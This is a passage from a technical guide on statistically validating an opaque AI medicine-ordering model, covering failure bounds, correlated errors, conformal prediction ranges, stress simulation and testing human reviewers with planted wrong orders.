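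A record with no shortages can also be a sign of a problem. The safety stock in the running example allows a 1% chance of running out, so 3,000 lines should have produced about 30 shortages. If staff find none, either most lines carry more safety stock than the 1% target requires, or the shortages are missing from the data because recorded use stops when stock runs out.

A language-model agent can give different orders on the same data, so staff also have to run it repeatedly on each case. If it completes 30 runs without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in that case is below about 9.5%. An agent that fails in 5% of runs would still pass all 30 about a fifth of the time.

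### Failures that come together

The rule of three assumes that each line is independent evidence. If the 3,000 lines include 50 from each of 60 weeks, they may not be independent, because a faulty data transfer or a bad software update can spoil many lines in the same week. Fifty sound lines from one week are therefore weaker evidence than 50 from different weeks.

A correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the lines in a week fail together. If ρ is 0.18 and one line fails, any other line from that week has a chance of about 18% of failing too, even if failures are very rare overall. With m lines from each week, a common approximation divides the number of lines by

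1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect here is 1 + 49 × 0.18, or about 9.8, so the 3,000 lines provide about as much information as 300 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on the rate of serious under-orders from 0.1% to 1%, or up to 50 a week and 2,600 a year before controls.

The result is nearly the same if failures happen only in bad weeks, when 18% of lines fail. A sample of 50 lines would almost certainly reveal a bad week, but 60 clean weeks show only that no more than about 5% of weeks are bad. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.9% (18% of 5%). At that rate, there would be no failures for months and then 900 in one week, rather than a steady 45 a week.

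Checking more lines in each week barely helps. If staff checked all 5,000 lines in each of the 60 weeks, the 300,000 lines would give about as much information as 333 independent lines. Staff need to check lines from more weeks, preferably weeks with different conditions.

Staff can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare. They can use the model's forecast errors or failures under the old system instead, or report the bound for several possible correlations. In the worst case, where all the lines in a week fail or none do, the 3,000 lines count as only 60 independent ones and the bound is 4.9%.

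Dependence this strong occurs in practice. For *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained 50 versions of a model on each of eight supply-chain tasks. Results on the same task had a correlation of 0.675, so by Lee's calculation the 400 results counted as only 11.7 independent ones.

Dependence between errors sometimes makes no difference to a conclusion. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared methods for forecasting monthly spending by 1,887 customers of a marketplace for field technicians. They found that nineteen methods clearly beat the company's own when they treated some 66,000 errors as separate evidence. All nineteen still did when they averaged the errors within each month and tested only the 25 monthly averages. The distributor can make the same check by treating each week as one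 observation. If a conclusion no longer holds, it depended on treating each line as separate evidence.

In the Beer Game experiment, the estimated risk of a very large order depends on whether orders or games are counted. After training, no agent in Long and colleagues' 30 games ordered 100 cases or more at once. Four agents ordering for 25 weeks in 30 games make 3,000 orders, which would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of such orders if they were independent. They aren't, because every order changes the stock on which later orders depend. Counting whole games is safer, and gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of games with an order that large.

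### Why testing can't show very low rates

Suppose the distributor wants to show that the model causes at most one serious under-order a year before controls, or one in 260,000 lines. If lines fail independently, this takes about 780,000 lines without a serious under-order, or three years of orders. If they fail together as in the example, each week provides less evidence than six independent lines, however many lines staff check, and the test would take about 2,700 years. The 2,700-year figure is rough because nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same at such low failure rates, but no plausible correction would make the test practical.

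Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one.

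Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 1.3 years. A replenishment model seems to qualify, since it orders weekly and a computer could rerun 780,000 lines at that speed in less than a day. But they also point out that the tester has to know whether each answer was right. For an order, that depends on what the hospital went on to need, which the distributor knows only for past weeks. Rerunning the same 60 weeks doesn't add new ones. Artificial demand can supply more, but then the result depends on how closely it matches real demand.

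Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the evidence in a form that an approver may find easier to use. If someone starts with no view about the failure rate and sees a system work for a period t₀ without failing, the chance that it will work for a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. If we count order lines instead of hours, then after 3,000 clean lines the next 5,000 have a 3/8 chance (37.5%) of all being clean. Even if lines fail independently, the first full week is more likely than not to include at least one serious under-order before controls are applied.

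An approver can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief, and that belief needs evidence too. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must already believe before testing that the chance is nearly even.

A vendor might cite its software's record with other customers as evidence. If the software has succeeded at all n companies that use it, and the approver began with no opinion, the chance of success at the next company is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance is about 92%, but only if the new customer is like the others. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody can yet convert a record from one setting into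 a prediction for another. A vendor's success with supermarkets is therefore weak evidence that its software will work for hospitals.

Finding and repairing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the common faults appear early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before an update is only partial evidence about the updated model.

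Testing is still useful despite these limits. Ten failures in 3,000 lines, for example, are enough to reject a model that should have had one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI with aviation, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout its development as well as from test flights. The buyer of an opaque model has seen few of the decisions made in developing it, so approval depends more heavily on tests and controls.

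### Ranges built from past errors

A failure count gives one rate for all orders, so it doesn't help anyone decide how much stock a particular hospital needs. Conformal prediction puts a range around each forecast. It works with an opaque model because it uses only past forecasts and the demand that followed.

The distributor takes 99 past forecasts not used to train the model and calculates how far each was from actual demand. It sorts the 99 errors by size and picks the 90th smallest. If that error is 25 vials and the model now forecasts 160 vials over four weeks, the range is 135 to 185.

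The range should contain actual demand 90% of the time. If the new case is like the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 100, so there is a 90 in 100 chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. With n past errors and an acceptable share of misses α, the distributor rounds (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and uses the past error in that position, counting from the smallest.

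This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every possible order of arrival was equally likely. It doesn't depend on how the model works or on demand following a bell curve. The survey *Are you sure?* (2026) notes that, under this condition, the guarantee holds even for small data sets.

For a hospital, only demand above the range causes a shortage, so the distributor should sort the errors by how far demand exceeded the forecast, with negative values where demand was lower. To allow a 1% chance of running out, it should use the largest of the 99 errors. If that error is 52 vials, stock on hand, in transit and on order should total 212 vials instead of the 207 from the bell-curve calculation. With fewer than 99 past cases, the method can't give a 99% limit.

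The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the distributor might have collected. If its own set contains no very bad month, the limit will be too low. None of the 99 errors exceeded the largest one, so by the rule of three, the chance that the next error will do so could be as high as about 3%.

#### What an average of 90% can hide

The guarantee applies to all cases together, not to each medicine separately. Suppose the ranges contain actual demand only 50% of the time for the rarest 5% of medicines, and 92% of the time for the rest. The overall figure is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 92%, or about 90%, as guaranteed. But if those rare medicines account for 250 of the 5,000 weekly lines, demand falls outside the range for about 125 of them each week.

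Islam and Mohammed found this pattern in their company's own system. Its 95% ranges contained the true figure 92% of the time for customers who spent steadily, but only 74% of the time for those with gaps between purchases. They ran a similar method on the Walmart sales from the M5 competition, where 95% ranges contained the true figure 86% of the time for products that sold steadily, 79% for those with gaps in demand and 68% for those whose demand also varied widely in size. The company's ranges drew only on each customer's own earlier forecasts, so small samples may explain part of the difference. A distributor would face the same difficulty with rarely used medicines.

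The method with the most accurate forecasts doesn't necessarily give the best ranges. In the marketplace data, the method with the smallest forecast errors ranked eleventh of 25 on a score that penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the actual value. For customers with irregular gaps, the two rankings were unrelated. They agreed much better on the Walmart data, so a buyer has to check both accuracy and ranges on its own products.

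Results on delivery times are more encouraging. In *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*, Ye et al. (2026) tested ranges meant to contain 80%, 90% and 95% of order arrival times, and each contained close to its intended share. Grouping past errors by the size of the forecast narrowed the ranges without making them less reliable. The distributor could use such ranges to plan for late deliveries as well as for high demand.

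Calibrating each group of medicines separately can correct poor coverage in one group, but it requires at least 9 past cases in that group for a 90% limit and 99 for a 99% limit. A hospital that uses an antidote three times a year would need 33 years to record 99 cases. The distributor can pool records of rarely used medicines from many hospitals, but the guarantee then applies to the pool as a whole and not to the antidote specifically.

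The range also does not show how far outside it demand may go. Its coverage can be the same for a medicine whose demand exceeds the upper limit by two vials once a year as for one whose demand exceeds it by 200 vials once a year.

### When the future stops resembling the past

Exchangeability is easiest to defend when old and new cases come from the same period. In a study of retail stock, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) splits products and stores at random within the same seven days. This is reasonable for testing the method, but a distributor can't use such a split because it has to learn from last year's errors to order for next month.

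Lee measured what can happen when conditions change between calibration and testing. In eight tasks, a model filled in details of business orders, such as the shipping conditions or the sales office. For such tasks, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a numerical range. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated the sets on records from February to July 2020 and tested them on later orders, aiming for 90% coverage.

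In the calibration period, coverage was between 84% and 99.9% on every task. Afterwards it stayed at 99.9% for the sales office but fell to 22% for shipping conditions, 14% for payment terms and 12% for the sales group. Standard tests for drift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their readings were almost unrelated to how far coverage fell. The distributor can therefore treat such an alarm as a reason to investigate, but can't use it to judge how bad the damage is.

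Part of the failure came from a poor choice of input. For shipping conditions and the sales group, the model relied most on the sales document number, and hardly any of those numbers appear in both the old and the new records. A buyer could have such an input removed. This input doesn't explain the whole failure, though, because coverage fell far less in a similar test on records from 2018 and 2019.

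Lee also proposes that staff check in advance whether a single input accounts for more than about 40% of the model's total SHAP values, because coverage tended to fall further when one did. The pattern held in gradient boosting but was weak in random forests and neural networks, and one of the tasks above the threshold lost no coverage. Staff can therefore use the threshold to decide which inputs to examine, but not to measure risk.

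#### Giving some past cases more weight

One way to allow for drift is to weight past cases by how well they represent future ones. If the change in the mix of cases is known, each past case's weight is the future frequency of such cases divided by their past frequency, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes.

Suppose small hospitals supplied 20 of 100 past errors and will make up 40% of future orders. The distributor gives each of their errors a weight of 2 and each error from a larger hospital a weight of 0.75. It then finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new case. Because the weights are unequal, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 80 equally weighted errors.

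The rule works only if small hospitals behave as small hospitals did in the past, so it fails if a new treatment changes what they use. It also doesn't work for a kind of hospital with no past cases to weight.

If nobody knows what has changed, the distributor can give recent errors more weight. Suppose it records one error a week and halves the weight every ten weeks. However long the record is, it then provides about as much information as 29 equally weighted errors. That is enough for a 90% limit but far too little for a 99% one. Reducing the weight of old errors faster leaves less information about rare errors.

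#### Adjusting the range after each result

Another approach adjusts the width of the range after each result. *CONTINA* (2025), a paper on forecasting traffic demand, traces this approach to a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. For a 90% range, the software might start by allowing 10% of cases to fall outside it. After each miss, it widens the range by lowering that allowance 0.9 percentage points, and after each success, it narrows the range by raising the allowance 0.1 points. These adjustments balance only if there is one miss for every nine successes, so over a long period the range misses about 10% of the time, even under drift.

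For hospital medicines, the weakness is that the range widens only after a miss, when a hospital may already have run out. An order in the running example has to last four weeks, so the distributor would learn of the miss only after placing several more orders. If some demand goes unrecorded because of shortages, the distributor might record the miss as a success and narrow the range.

A range may also be too wide to use once its coverage has recovered. When Lee applied this method to the sales group, coverage rose by 72 points, but the sets of possible answers then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 options. For a medicine, this would be like forecasting a need for between 0 and 500 vials. Such a range accurately reflects the uncertainty, and a buyer could treat it as a signal to stop automatic ordering.

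Other recent tests show why the long-run average is a poor measure of these methods. *conformalForecast* (2026), which presents software for updating ranges over time, includes an example with data for New South Wales. Coverage was close to 90% over the whole test but swung widely when measured over only the latest 100 ranges. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) includes a test on M5 sales in which the software received the outcome of only about one forecast in five. On real data, the competing methods had similar average coverage but differed in their coverage in the tail. A distributor should therefore ask a vendor for coverage in the worst 100-week stretch and the worst group of products, as well as the average.

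### Rare and severe events

Records from sixty ordinary weeks contain little evidence about a national shortage or the closure of a major port. The distributor has to construct scenarios for such events, and every method of doing this relies on assumptions it can't fully check against the records.

#### Stress scenarios

In a stress test, staff describe a disruption, enter it into a test copy of the ordering system and measure the harm. Suppose deliveries of a medicine stop for six weeks while weekly demand rises from 1,000 packs to 1,300. A distributor holding 3,000 packs would run out in a little over two weeks, and hospitals would be short 4,800 packs by the end of the six weeks. Staff can then check whether the model orders early to cover the shortfall, or treats the empty shelves as low demand and orders less.

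A stress test estimates how much harm an event would cause, not how likely the event is. Records put only a loose bound on that probability. By the same calculation as for clean order lines, twenty years without a six-week interruption are compatible with a yearly probability of up to 14%.

If a bridge holds more than its expected traffic, engineers can often infer that lighter traffic is safe. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to software, which fails more often from particular combinations of events than from too much of one thing. They regard stress tests as more useful for finding software faults than for measuring reliability. A model may handle demand rises of 30% and 50% but fail at 40%, because at that level an order happens to reach a spending cap just as a product code changes.

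Staff can partly make up for this by working backwards from a harm, such as ten hospitals going without a medicine for two weeks. They have software search for the smallest disruption that causes it. The search may find combinations of events that nobody would have thought to list, but it covers only the inputs staff let it vary.

#### Simulating the supply network

Staff can use a simulation to estimate the probability of shortages. The simulation represents hospitals, warehouses, suppliers and transport, draws demand and disruptions at random, and runs the ordering model week by week. After 10,000 simulated years, staff can count how often each hospital ran out and for how long. The simulation also tracks how each order affects later stock. A replay of old records can't do this, because a different order would have changed the stock recorded in every later week.

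A simulation's results depend on what its builders assumed. Suppose two suppliers of a medicine each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.25% of years, or once in 400. If both buy their active ingredient from the same factory and that factory causes nearly all their failures, they fail together in almost 5% of years, or about once in 20. If the builders left out the factory, simulating a million years would make their estimate more precise but would not reveal the omission.

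The distributor can test a simulation by checking whether it reproduces past shortages that were not used to build it. If it reproduces ordinary shortages, that is evidence that it is reliable in ordinary weeks, but much weaker evidence that it is reliable in a crisis, when suppliers ration and hospitals hoard.

#### Making rare events common

If an event happens once in 10,000 simulated months, a run of 10,000 months will contain about one. Rare-event sampling makes the event more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate to account for the change.

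Suppose each of two suppliers fails in 1% of months, independently, so both fail in one month in 10,000. The software raises each probability to 50%, and both suppliers now fail in a quarter of the simulated months. Each such month gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one:

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.0004

In 10,000 simulated months, about 2,500 have a double failure. Their weights add up to 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of one month in 10,000. The distributor now has 2,500 examples, instead of one, of what its ordering model does in such a month. If the model leaves hospitals short in 500 of them, the estimated rate of shortages from this cause is one month in 50,000.

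The person who sets up the simulation has to guess how the harm comes about. If shortages also occur when a changed product code resets the forecast, and the software doesn't make code changes more common, the simulation may contain no code changes. The estimate would then be precise but far too low. Staff could check a transparent model's rules for other causes of shortages, but with an opaque model they have to rely on searches, past failures and the hazards that explanations have suggested.

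#### Measuring the worst cases

An average over many years can hide a few very bad ones. The table compares the number of patient-days without medicine under two hypothetical ordering systems over 100 simulated years.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| In each of the 95 best years | 10 | 19 |
| In each of the 5 worst years | 200 | 29 |
| Average over all years | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest figure in the best 95 years | 10 | 19 |
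| Average of the worst 5% of years | 200 | 29 |

The overall averages are equal. A limit based on the best 95% of years would even make System A look better, because it leaves out the worst 5%. Only the average of those worst years, called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk in finance, shows that a bad year under System A is almost seven times as harmful.

This measure needs a lot of data. In 30 runs of an agent, the worst 5% is one and a half runs, so a single unlucky run largely determines the result. In 20 years of records, the worst 5% is one year. Simulation can supply thousands of years, but its mistakes then affect the measure, and they are likely to be largest in the worst cases. The measure can also miss even rarer events. If one year in 1,000 would bring a loss of 5,000 patient-days, most samples of 100 years won't include it.

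### Comparing the methods

None of these methods requires a view inside the model, but several require the vendor to let the distributor run it.

| Method | Access needed | What it bounds or estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure count | Orders as the model proposed them, and true demand | Average failure rate under past conditions | Unrecorded shortages, new conditions and, unless staff allow for it, failures that come together |
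| Repeated runs of an agent | Permission to run it many times on the same data | Failure rate in the cases tested | Other cases and later versions |
| Conformal prediction | Past forecasts and true demand | Average share of cases outside the range | Poor coverage of rare medicines, and how far demand exceeds the range |
| Weighting past cases | The same, plus knowledge of what has changed or recent results | The same share under gradual or known change | Sudden change and kinds of cases never seen before |
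| Adjusting the range after each result | Prompt and complete reports of demand | Long-run share of misses | Patients harmed before the range widens |
| Stress scenario | A test copy of the whole ordering system | Harm if that event happens | How likely the event is, and events nobody tried |
| Network simulation | A test copy, plus data on stock, suppliers and transport | How often harm occurs if the assumptions hold | Shared causes that the builders left out |
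| Rare-event sampling | The same, plus control of the simulated disruptions | Probability of harm by a known route | Harm by any other route |
| Average of the worst 5% | Many recorded or simulated years | Severity of bad years | Disasters too rare to appear in the sample |

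## Measuring the checks and deciding whether to accept what remains

The distributor's 3,000 clean order lines are consistent with up to 5 serious under-orders a week, before controls catch any, if lines fail independently, and up to 50 if they fail together. How many wrong orders reach a hospital depends on how well the controls work, which the distributor also has to measure.

### What each control can catch

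A floor is the smallest order, or the smallest total of stock and orders, that the software accepts. Suppose the distributor requires the stock on hand, on its way and ordered today to cover at least four weeks of recorded use. For the hospital that uses 40 vials a week, the floor is 160 vials. This would stop an order of zero when the shelves are nearly empty. It would not stop the mistaken forecast of 30 vials a week, which gives a target of 167 vials and leaves a 36% chance of running out. A floor of 180 would catch that error, but a total of 180 vials still leaves a 16% chance of running out. A floor of 207 would reduce the chance to 1%, but the floor would then set the order whenever the model's target was lower.

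A floor can also fail for the same reason as the model. If past stockouts have lowered recorded use to 30 vials a week, the four-week floor drops to 120 vials at the same time as the forecast drops.

A cap is the largest order that the software accepts. It catches a mistaken order for 500 vials instead of 50, and it can prevent panic orders, as the spending limit did in the Beer Game. But a cap set at twice normal use would cause a shortage if an outbreak tripled demand, so the software should hold an order above the cap for a person to check instead of reducing it.

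A fallback rule takes over when the software detects a reason not to rely on the model, such as a stock figure that is two days old or a change the vendor made to the model without notice. The rule might order with exponential smoothing until staff find the cause. It doesn't help when the model's output is wrong but looks normal, and it can have faults of its own. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard ordering rule that couldn't detect lost shipments. If 100 vials went missing in transit, the rule in the running example would count them as on their way and leave the hospital 100 vials short until someone deleted the shipment record.

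Alarms can reveal an error after the model has placed an order. A low-stock alarm works whatever caused the shortage, but it has to leave time to act. If the lead time is three weeks, an alarm that goes off when two weeks of stock remain is too late for a normal order, and the distributor would need an emergency delivery. Staff may also start to dismiss alarms if too many are false. If an alarm flags 80% of 5 wrong orders a week and 2% of about 5,000 sound ones, it will flag 4 wrong orders and about 100 sound ones, so only about one alarm in 26 will point to an error.

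An alarm on the week's total can catch failures that happen in the same week. In the earlier example of a bad week, 900 of the 5,000 lines failed. If each of those orders were half the right size, and the lines were otherwise similar, the total would be about 9% too low. Comparing the total with a separate forecast might reveal this even if each order looked plausible.

Spare stock also protects patients until it runs out, whatever caused the error. Ten hospitals like the one in the running example together hold 470 vials of safety stock. If their demand varies independently, a shared reserve of about 147 vials would keep the chance of running out to 1%. But if the model forecasts 30 vials a week instead of 40 for each hospital, their combined stock target will be 400 vials too low.

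### When people overrule the software

A pharmacist can catch errors that no rule covers, because she may know that a ward is about to open or that last month's record is wrong. But people also change recommendations that were right. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies whose planners could adjust the software's figures. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

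*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives separate figures for a retailer and for three manufacturers, one of them a pharmaceutical company. Upward adjustments reduced the manufacturers' median error from 20.2% to 17.6% but raised the retailer's from 21.2% to 43.2%. Downward adjustments reduced the median error for both.

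A hospital supplier that raises a forecast too far wastes stock, but one that lowers it wrongly can leave patients without medicine. In 28% of the manufacturers' downward adjustments, demand turned out to be higher than the software had originally forecast. The distributor could therefore let one pharmacist raise an order for a critical medicine but require two to lower it. The 2006 analysis left out products with very low sales, so it doesn't show how well people judge rarely used medicines.

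Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a car-parts retailer. The software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from stores, and the buyers rejected more than half of its choices. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random, for 12 months. The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable overall. But for new products, the buyers' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The researchers suggest that buyers learned about demand for new parts from suppliers, while the software had no sales history for them.

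The experiment concerned which products to keep, not how much to order, and profit is a poor measure of safety. A hospital may need to keep an antidote that it almost never uses, even though a shop would lose money by keeping a part that almost nobody buys. The result for new products is more useful to the distributor. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* supports it, reporting that managers at a large retailer could improve forecasts when there was little history or much uncertainty. But their changes could do harm when they were under pressure from people with other interests. The distributor should therefore send lines for new products and new hospitals to a pharmacist who doesn't report to anyone whose bonus depends on keeping stock low.

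Overrides can also come from habit and workload. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied software that recommends clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara. A pilot had raised revenue by almost 6%, but when Zara introduced the software more widely, managers often ignored its recommendations and kept following an old rule of thumb based on how fast stock was selling. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers showed a weak opposite tendency.

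Zara first showed managers the revenue that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. When Zara added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. The study examined why managers departed from the recommendations but didn't measure whether they caught the software's mistakes. A distributor therefore can't infer from a high override rate that its reviewers are careful, or from a low one that the model is good.

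Reviewers can cause a shortage by changing when an order goes out, even if they leave the quantity alone. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab, 2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place others it didn't. The distributor should record delays as well as changes in quantity.

### Whether seeing the model helps

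In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up either two or eight weighted inputs. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the prediction.

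People who saw the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's prices. But they didn't follow those prices more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. Another apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

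The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected errors better in an experiment where everyone wrote down an estimate before seeing the model's.

The result suggests that adding an explanation to a screen of orders can make routine review worse. It doesn't weaken the case for transparent models where staff need to trace a fault, because the participants weren't experts and none had hours to investigate a suspicious prediction. For routine review, the distributor could flag unusual lines and have the pharmacist enter her own quantity for some of them before she sees the model's.

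### Recent experiments with AI recommendations

Baek and colleagues tested people and language models together in a simulated ordering game. Each of 69 participants played three games based on real demand data, with the work divided differently in each. The table shows average profit on a common scale, where higher is better. The standard rule calculates an order from past demand, and the AI is a language model that can follow or change the rule's recommendation.

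| Who decides | Average result |
|---|---|
| Standard rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
| AI alone | 0.482 |
| AI, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with the AI's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

In the game, people who made every decision with the AI's help did better than the AI alone, partly because they noticed lost shipments it missed. People who only gave it occasional guidance did not improve its results. This suggests that a distributor may gain little from having a pharmacist supervise thousands of automatic orders from a distance. But participants managed one product at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewing every order would still help with 5,000 lines a week. The game also measured profit, and it revealed the true demand even after a stockout, which hospital records often don't.

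Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine paid members of the public to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A pharmacist reviewing real orders may therefore be less prone to this bias than the participants in many published experiments, but the distributor can find out only by testing its own pharmacists.

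### Planting wrong orders

A direct test of a reviewer is to plant wrong orders among real ones and count how many she corrects. Staff take order lines whose correct quantities they know and introduce errors the model might make. These could include a forecast that is a quarter too low, an outdated stock figure, or a mix-up between packs and single vials. The pharmacist knows that such tests happen but not when, and the software restores the right quantity before anything ships.

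Suppose the distributor plants 50 wrong orders and the pharmacist corrects 40, or 80%. Wilson's formula, a common method for small samples, gives a range for the true rate:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is 0.8, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 67% to 89%, so the pharmacist may miss between 11% and 33% of wrong orders. If she corrected 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

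The distributor should report obvious and plausible errors separately. If 25 of the 50 errors were obvious and she corrected all 25, she corrected only 15 of the 25 plausible ones, or 60%. The interval for plausible errors is then 41% to 77%, and planting more plausible errors would narrow it.

#### Counting corrections

*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who were checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disputed 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. But they often noticed an error without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. The distributor should therefore count an error as caught only if the pharmacist changes the order to a quantity that would last.

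The measurement should also count the sound orders that the reviewer changes. If she reviews 200 sound orders a week and wrongly changes 10% of them, she makes 20 wrong changes, and any change that lowers an order could cause a shortage.

#### Testing the whole route

The pharmacist in the running example reviews only the order lines that the software flags as unusual, so staff have to plant test errors before the software selects those lines. If the software flags 80% of the wrong orders and she corrects 80% of those, the review as a whole corrects only 64% of the wrong orders.

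*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar process for American food-aid payments, with both rates set at 80%. Even when the researchers assumed that AI would flag every error of the kinds it could detect, other kinds went unflagged. When staff also reviewed unflagged cases, 27 jurisdictions reached the target instead of 21. These results depend on assumed rates, but the distributor can apply the same reasoning by sending the pharmacist a random sample of unflagged lines each week.

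Some errors are omissions, which leave no line to review. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. Someone reviewing a list of orders could likewise overlook a hospital missing from it. The errors planted to test the order review should therefore include missing lines, and software should compare each week's list with the previous week's.

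Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model checked financial figures in another model's drafts. It caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test involved no people, but a pharmacist with ten seconds per order is also likely to miss more than one with two minutes. The distributor should run its test at normal staffing, including holidays, and spread it over many weeks. Planting fifty errors in one week would make errors far more common than usual and might make the pharmacist more alert.

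An AI checker could check all 5,000 lines, which the pharmacist can't. Testing it on the same planted orders would show what it misses, but a high score alone wouldn't show how much it adds to the distributor's existing controls.

### Combining the floor and the reviewer

Suppose tests show that the floor misses 10% of wrong orders and the pharmacist misses 20%. The share that gets past both is

share missed by the floor × share of those that the pharmacist also misses

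If their misses are independent, she misses 20% of the wrong orders that pass the floor, so 20% of 10%, or 2%, of all wrong orders get past both controls. If she misses every wrong order that the floor misses, 10% get past both. Out of 100 wrong orders, she would then miss the ten that passed the floor and ten others that the floor caught. Her overall miss rate is 20% in both cases, so testing each control separately can't distinguish them.

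The floor and the pharmacist's review will probably miss some of the same errors. A quantity that is only slightly too small is more likely to pass the floor, and it also looks normal to a pharmacist. If she judges orders against the same recorded use that sets the floor, a mistake in those records will affect both checks.

To measure the overlap, staff can plant 50 wrong orders that they know will pass the floor. The combined controls miss about 2% if the pharmacist corrects 40 of these orders, and 8% if she corrects only 10. To do better, she may need information that does not depend on past deliveries, such as a hospital's count of patients receiving the medicine.

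### The completed example

The distributor can now combine the bounds on the model with the results for the controls. Suppose that, before seeing any results, it set a limit of six serious under-orders a year. The rows of the table give the bound before controls, and the columns give the share of wrong orders that passes both controls. The cells show serious under-orders per year.

| Before controls | 2% pass (independent misses) | 10% pass (same misses) |
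|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 a week, or 260 a year (lines fail independently) | About 5 | 26 |
| Up to 50 a week, or 2,600 a year (failures come together) | 52 | 260 |

Only the top left cell meets the limit of six. The figures are upper bounds, and the true number of hospital shortages may be far below all of them. A figure above six means that the distributor hasn't shown that the risk is low enough.

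The cells aren't strict 95% bounds either, because they multiply an upper bound on the model's failures by best estimates of the controls' miss rates. If the pharmacist's true miss rate is 33%, the upper end of her interval, the top left cell rises from about 5 to 8.6 and no longer meets the limit. To get a strict 95% bound on the result, the distributor could use an upper bound for each of the three measurements, each with a 1.7% chance of being too low, for a total of 5%. Changing the bound on the model's failures alone would raise the figure before controls from 260 a year to about 355.

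The bottom row may also be too low. If 900 orders fail in one week, a pharmacist who corrects 80% of wrong orders when there are only a few won't have time to give each one the same attention.

#### What to measure next

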